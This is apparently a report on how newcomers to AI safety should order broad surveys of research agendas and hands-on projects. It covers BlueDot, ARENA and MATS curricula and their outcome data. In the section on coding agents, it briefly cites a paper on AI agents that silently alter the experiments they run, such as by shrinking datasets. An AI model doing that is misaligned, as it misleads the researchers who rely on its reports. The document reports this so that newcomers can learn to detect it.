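| Hours of survey (s) | Total hours (T) | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,000 | 10.3% |
| 140 | 2,000 | 11.6% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 12.3% |
| 30 | 200 | 13.8% |
| 140 | 200 | over 100% |

A 30-hour course takes very little time for someone with a full year. If it lets her rule out one of the ten agendas, her chance of choosing correctly rises to 11.1%, above the 10.3% needed to justify the course. Spending half the year on a survey is much harder to justify, because she would have to become four times as likely to choose correctly.

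If the software engineer with only 200 hours spent 140 of them surveying all 70 agendas, even a perfect choice at the end wouldn't make up for the lost time. Someone planning five years of research could spend six months surveying and need only a slightly better choice to make up for the time. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about surveys. Rohin Shah, who defended months of reading and thinking, did his as a graduate student with years of research ahead.

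The model leaves out a lot, including any value in nine of the agendas and any research skills a survey might teach. It also doesn't show how much a survey improves the choice. Experts who have studied these agendas for years still disagree about them, so a beginner is unlikely to find the best one in 30 hours. She might rule out a weak one, or one that doesn't suit her. But a survey could also make her choice worse if it steers her towards whatever is fashionable, as sparse autoencoders were in early 2024.

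### Depth and breadth in school science

A large study of American students gives some outside evidence for depth. *Depth Versus Breadth* (Schwartz, Sadler and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 8,310 students in introductory biology, chemistry or physics at 55 randomly chosen colleges and universities about what they had covered in high school science. Students who had spent at least a month on one major topic, such as mechanics, earned higher college grades than those who reported no topic in depth. Students who had covered every major topic had no advantage in chemistry or physics, and did significantly worse in biology.

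Cavanagh (2009), in *'Depth' Matters in High School Science Studies*, reports that physics students whose courses had depth without breadth performed as if they'd had two-thirds of a year more preparation than students with the opposite mix. In chemistry, the gain from depth was about a quarter of a year. In biology, an emphasis on breadth was associated with a loss of about half a year. Sadler suggested that students who master something learn how much work understanding takes, and have time to get rid of misconceptions.

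The researchers controlled for family background, mathematics and English ability, and the rigour of the high school course. But the students reported their courses' coverage from memory, and teachers who spend a month on mechanics may be better teachers in other ways. The study also didn't establish how much depth is best or which topics to cover in depth.

The result transfers to alignment only loosely. College physics repeats much of high school physics, while an interpretability specialist who moves to theory would find much less overlap. The students also weren't choosing a field, and helping people choose one is the main purpose of surveying agendas. The result mostly supports studying a topic in depth within a broader course, and gives no reason to skip the course.

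### When AI writes the code and picks the experiments

In 2025, Nanda already attributed a good part of the improvement in his students' work to better language models. Since then, AI agents have taken over much more of the research process, including some of the decisions about what to try next.

Mini-projects therefore take less time. If an agent does in an afternoon what used to take a beginner three days, she can try interpretability, control and evaluations in the time one of them used to take. But she will learn less about her fit from each, because she'll find out whether she likes asking questions and judging results, but not whether she could have got the experiment to work herself.

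Ryan Kidd of MATS distinguishes Connectors, who define new research agendas, from Iterators, who develop them through experiments and analysis. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he says organizations have mostly wanted Iterators, but this is starting to change as organizations grow and coding agents make engineering easier. If that continues, newcomers will gain less from months of coding practice and more from knowing which questions are worth asking, which reading broadly helps with.

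Relying on an agent for breadth has its own risk. In *Agentic scientist*, Monperrus cites a *Nature* paper that found AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%. He explains that agents go where data is plentiful and abandon strange or difficult problems. Much of alignment consists of such problems.

Researchers still need hands-on skill to check what agents do. Monperrus also describes an August 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues on agents that silently alter the experiments they run, for example by cutting down the dataset. A newcomer who has never prepared a dataset will struggle to notice. Experience seems to matter inside companies as well. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some teams at frontier AI companies are moving towards agents that build entire features on their own,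 but senior engineers use them far more effectively than others do. In September 2026, MATS still assessed applicants to its empirical track on both technical implementation and research taste.

Nanda's rules for coding with AI are a sensible way to handle this. He tells newcomers to write code themselves when learning a new library, and to use a model only as a tutor for exercises. He also advises them to rewrite by hand, before publishing, any key experiment that a model mostly wrote. A beginner could do her first mini-project this way, then give later ones to an agent and use the time she saves to look for mistakes in its results.

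## What courses, reading lists and fellowships recommend

Many newcomers join a course or fellowship whose organizers have already decided whether breadth or depth comes first. A common route starts with a few dozen hours surveying the field, then moves to coding exercises or a small project, and then to a longer project under a mentor. Different organizations run these stages, and those running the later ones tend to assume that applicants already know what the earlier ones teach.

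### From a reading group to BlueDot

AGI Safety Fundamentals, the survey course Neel Nanda took, grew out of a reading group in Cambridge. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same ideas. The usual advice in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, and to talk to researchers. But beginners couldn't tell the important posts from half-finished ideas, and researchers didn't have time to explain the basics to everyone who asked. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, designed a curriculum, and Dewi Erwan ran the course.

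About 150 people took part in one round in 2021. They met in groups of four to six for an hour and a half each week, after up to two hours of core reading. The curriculum Ngo published late that year had this order:

| Week | Topic | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Machine learning | Neural networks and how training works |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | What it might be like and when it might arrive |
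| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Why AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended |
| 3 | Threat models | How misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, and types of solution |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Training on human examples and feedback |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks | Splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check; debate between models |
| 6 | Other paradigms | Interpretability and mathematical theory |
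| 7 | Governance | What governments and institutions could do |
| 8 | Projects | A project of the participant's choice, presented several weeks later |

Week 6 of the course covered both interpretability and the theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization. The core readings took an hour for interpretability and 55 minutes for theory. That is long enough to learn what each group of researchers is trying to do, but not to judge whether they will succeed. The course didn't aim to teach programming or machine learning, and its organizers referred people who mainly wanted those skills to other resources.

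A survey course can pass on assumptions as well as correct them. One early participant in Ngo's course had always assumed that a superintelligent AI must pursue goals, and learned from a reading that this was open to question. When the revised curriculum made a different reading on the question optional, the participant pointed out that that week's required readings now essentially took goals for granted. Ngo agreed and swapped in a reading that discussed the question.

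Erwan co-founded BlueDot Impact in 2022. In a later version of the alignment course, BlueDot included separate units on mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight, and robustness and control. None of the units covered theory.

BlueDot Impact rebuilt its courses in 2025 because its staff thought they weren't comprehensive enough for the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, announced in December 2024, prompted the change. Its results in coding and mathematics surprised even experts. BlueDot's staff interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and heard incompatible strategies. Some wanted governments to control AI training centrally, while others wanted to decentralize it and make society more resilient.

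BlueDot's answer was "defence in depth", an engineering principle of using several independent safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Its staff sorted AI safety work into five layers: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining what models do, withstanding the harm they cause, and adapting society to AGI. Technical safety research contributes mainly to detecting and constraining. BlueDot therefore asks newcomers in its new courses to consider whether to do technical research at all before they compare technical research agendas.

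### BlueDot's order in late 2026

BlueDot Impact strongly recommends, but doesn't require, taking its *AGI Strategy* course before *Technical AI Safety*. *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours, and one of its intended audiences is people heading for technical work who want the strategic picture first. The technical course takes another 30 hours, in six equal units. In each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material for two hours with about eight others and an expert.

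BlueDot Impact's course spends at most four units, or 20 of its 30 hours, on the research agendas themselves. The opening unit, *The technical challenge with AI*, has nearly two hours of required resources on why building AI safely is hard, and the course also covers how to start contributing.

A course can be enough to change someone's direction. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* is by a software engineer who had read about AI safety before but found whole areas they had never seriously engaged with. The unit on mechanistic interpretability changed what the engineer worked on. This is one graduate's story, and it doesn't show that interpretability was the better choice.

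BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* is an optional 25-hour project that follows the course and ends with a published write-up. Graduates get priority. Participants usually extend a paper or improve research code, and an expert leads a weekly check-in. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, which evaluates AI models, and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability.

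BlueDot Impact recommends doing a project for reasons similar to Nanda's. In *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, it says that graduates who are unsure how to contribute will learn far more from trying the work than from reading or talking to people. The advice is for people who can already complete a simple coding project, and BlueDot tells those with strong portfolios to apply for jobs first.

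BlueDot's whole sequence takes 80 hours, and a newcomer who follows it starts her project after 55. Nanda's guide, which people cite for depth-first learning, allows up to 200 hours for the basics of interpretability before the first mini-project. So BlueDot gets people to a project sooner, even though it starts with a survey. Nanda's students spend much of their preparation writing code, while BlueDot expects people to know how to code by the time they start the sprint.

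### ARENA and MATS

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an in-person programme in London that teaches mostly through coding exercises. Its latest run lasted from October 5 to November 6, 2026. The previous run, from May to June, had an optional week on neural networks, a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations, and a final week for projects. Participants work in pairs to build a version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch and to reproduce results from important interpretability papers. They learn both sparse autoencoders and linear probes, so they can compare the two, which many enthusiasts didn't do in 2024.

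This breadth is practical. After three weeks, a participant has tried two of the main families of safety research and learned a training method that many others depend on, though she hasn't read about 70 agendas. The organizers have had trouble keeping the mix balanced. In their report on the second run, in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall listed helping participants form their own views about different agendas as one of their three goals. They admitted that mechanistic interpretability had taken up a very large share of the time, and thought courses like theirs were partly why it was so popular with newcomers. It had 8 of the 24 teaching days then, and 5 of 20 in mid-2026. ARENA has also added exercises on AI control.

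ARENA's reports list no survey course as a requirement, but ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme" and advertises mainly where people already know something about the subject. The organizers invited at least two speakers a week, and participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners.

MATS, the mentoring programme Nanda recruits through, is much narrower once it starts. It places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort, and fellows work within their mentor's research stream. In the introduction to a reading list on AI safety strategy, MATS assumed that the average scholar had already gained some breadth by completing BlueDot's alignment course. It expected most improvement to come from repeated practice with feedback, but thought scholars would also benefit from reading core literature and discussing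 it with peers.

Its admissions process rewards something else. An unsigned analysis of MATS's selection for summer 2026 gives the formula for ranking applicants to the empirical track:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The research skills score is first multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the work, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. If two applicants both score 8 out of 10 for research skills, the one with directly relevant experience gets 4.0 points and the one with distant experience gets 2.4. The second applicant would need to score about 4.6 points higher out of 10 on technical execution to make up the difference.

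The MATS formula doesn't measure how many agendas an applicant understands. She still has to choose from about 100 mentors, which is hard to do well without some idea of what they work on, but a second project in one area raises her score more than a first project in another.

### Guides and lists

The right order also depends on the kind of research. For empirical work, 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* puts technical skills first. It recommends learning Python, the mathematics and basic machine learning, then learning about safety through courses such as ARENA and BlueDot's alignment course. Some engineers can be hired with little knowledge of safety, but anyone who wants to identify useful work will eventually have to learn about the field. The guide also includes a rough test from Google DeepMind, whether an applicant can reproduce a typical machine learning paper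 in a few hundred hours, which could take up all the time of the software engineer with 200 hours.

For theory, 80,000 Hours recommends learning more about safety and less about engineering. A newcomer who has the basics could read about a single topic for 10 to 100 hours, then spend about as long trying to come up with new ideas on it. This is depth-first learning on a small scale, although Benson-Tilsen would probably cut the reading. People who want an academic career should read many more papers and could write a survey of a topic.

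The guide draws on Charlie Rogers-Smith's earlier *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) and refers readers to the papers he suggests replicating. Replicating papers to learn research was therefore standard advice well before coding agents made it quicker.

80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) lists 67 resources, starting with overviews and going on to courses, projects, researchers' advice and fellowships. Someone who worked through it in order would survey the field first, but 80,000 Hours doesn't tell readers to do that. They could easily start with the projects section, which opens with a page of ideas from AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI safety. Some of the overviews come from organizations with their own priorities, such as the AI company Anthropic and the funder Coefficient Giving, so they are more useful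 for learning what those organizations would like to see than as neutral guides to the field.

The list also includes the yearly shallow review, which sets no order of study. BlueDot Impact assigns it in *Pick your project*, the first unit of the sprint, as one of three required resources with a combined reading time of ten minutes. In that time, participants can only skim it for project ideas, which is probably a better use of it for most beginners than reading it through.

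None of these guides gives a clear point at which to stop surveying the field, but a careers adviser who has spoken to hundreds of people hoping to enter it does. The adviser recommends a couple of dozen hours of basic reading, until a newcomer could talk to someone at an AI safety conference for 30 minutes and seem to understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. This test is useful because newcomers can try it. The adviser then suggests testing several kinds of work with small projects over a weekend or a few evenings.

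### What happened to the participants

The best attendance data come from BlueDot's old alignment course, which taught for eight weeks before a project phase. Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 74% of participants attended the last learning session, 39% attended the last project session and 36% submitted a project. In the March 2023 course, an estimated 44% reached the end of the learning phase and 17% submitted a project.

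By these figures, a course that leaves the project until last loses about half its remaining participants before they do the part that would tell them most about whether the work suits them. But some may have wanted only an overview. BlueDot had also moved people into new groups for the project phase, and several facilitators blamed this for the losses. Some participants skipped sessions because they preferred to work alone or meet their facilitator privately.

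When Jones asked participants what had been most valuable, 63% of responses mentioned the readings and exercises and 15% mentioned the independent project. The comparison understates the value of projects, because most participants never finished one.

BlueDot Impact's figures on jobs are harder to interpret. In 2025, it counted about 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates (20%) in "high-impact jobs". By late 2026, it had trained more than 10,000 people and described hundreds of them as working on making AI go well, which would be under 10%. The change may only reflect a stricter definition. Both totals include people who studied governance or biosecurity, so neither percentage is a success rate for the technical course.

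ARENA surveys its participants before and after the programme. These are the average ratings that the 26 people who completed the mid-2026 run gave their own skills, out of 10:

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch (a machine learning library) | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluations of language models | 3.7 | 7.3 |

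Participants' confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7. On average, they guessed that learning the five weeks of material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all, rather than speed. Five weeks of full-time practice very likely taught them something, but confidence ratings don't measure whether a participant chose a better agenda.

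Six of the 26 ARENA participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the programme ended, but all six had received their offers before it started, so the programme could easily get credit for what they had already achieved. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of those applications came about directly through the programme.

The main evidence on MATS is an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents. Of the 106 whose results are broken down by cohort, about 64% reported publishing something after the programme. The rate was 83% in one of the earlier cohorts and 33% in the most recent, whose members had had less time to publish. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more eager to respond.

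The employment results are too inconsistent to use. The table of cohorts shows between 83% and 100% of respondents at AI safety organizations, but the written summary gives a range of 50% to more than 80%. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three total 75 mentions and have more to do with getting hired than with learning research. The analysis has no ratings of alumni's depth, breadth or research taste, which would have been most relevant here.

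These data can't show which order works better, partly because the programmes select people who were likely to succeed anyway. ARENA had 571 applications for its mid-2026 run, and 12 of the 26 who finished had a PhD or were working on one. MATS had roughly 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers. According to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants even for its introductory strategy course, and looks for people who are already applying for jobs, building things or talking to people in the field. People like that would probably do fairly well whether they first surveyed the field, did a project or did neither.

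Comparing a programme's graduates with its rejected applicants would mostly measure how well the programme selects people. Comparing BlueDot's graduates with ARENA's wouldn't isolate the effect of order either, because the programmes also differ in length, teaching and intake. Within each programme, everyone follows much the same sequence, so nobody did the same things in the opposite order.

BlueDot could find out by randomly assigning accepted applicants who can code to take either the 30-hour course or the 25-hour project first, then checking a year later how many were doing technical safety work. Suppose 20% succeed with one order (p₁) and 25% with the other (p₂). The standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, gives the number of people needed in each group:

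n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 1,090

The trial would need about 2,180 people in total. ARENA would have to run 84 cohorts of 26 to enrol that many, but BlueDot has trained more than twice that number since its 2025 redesign.
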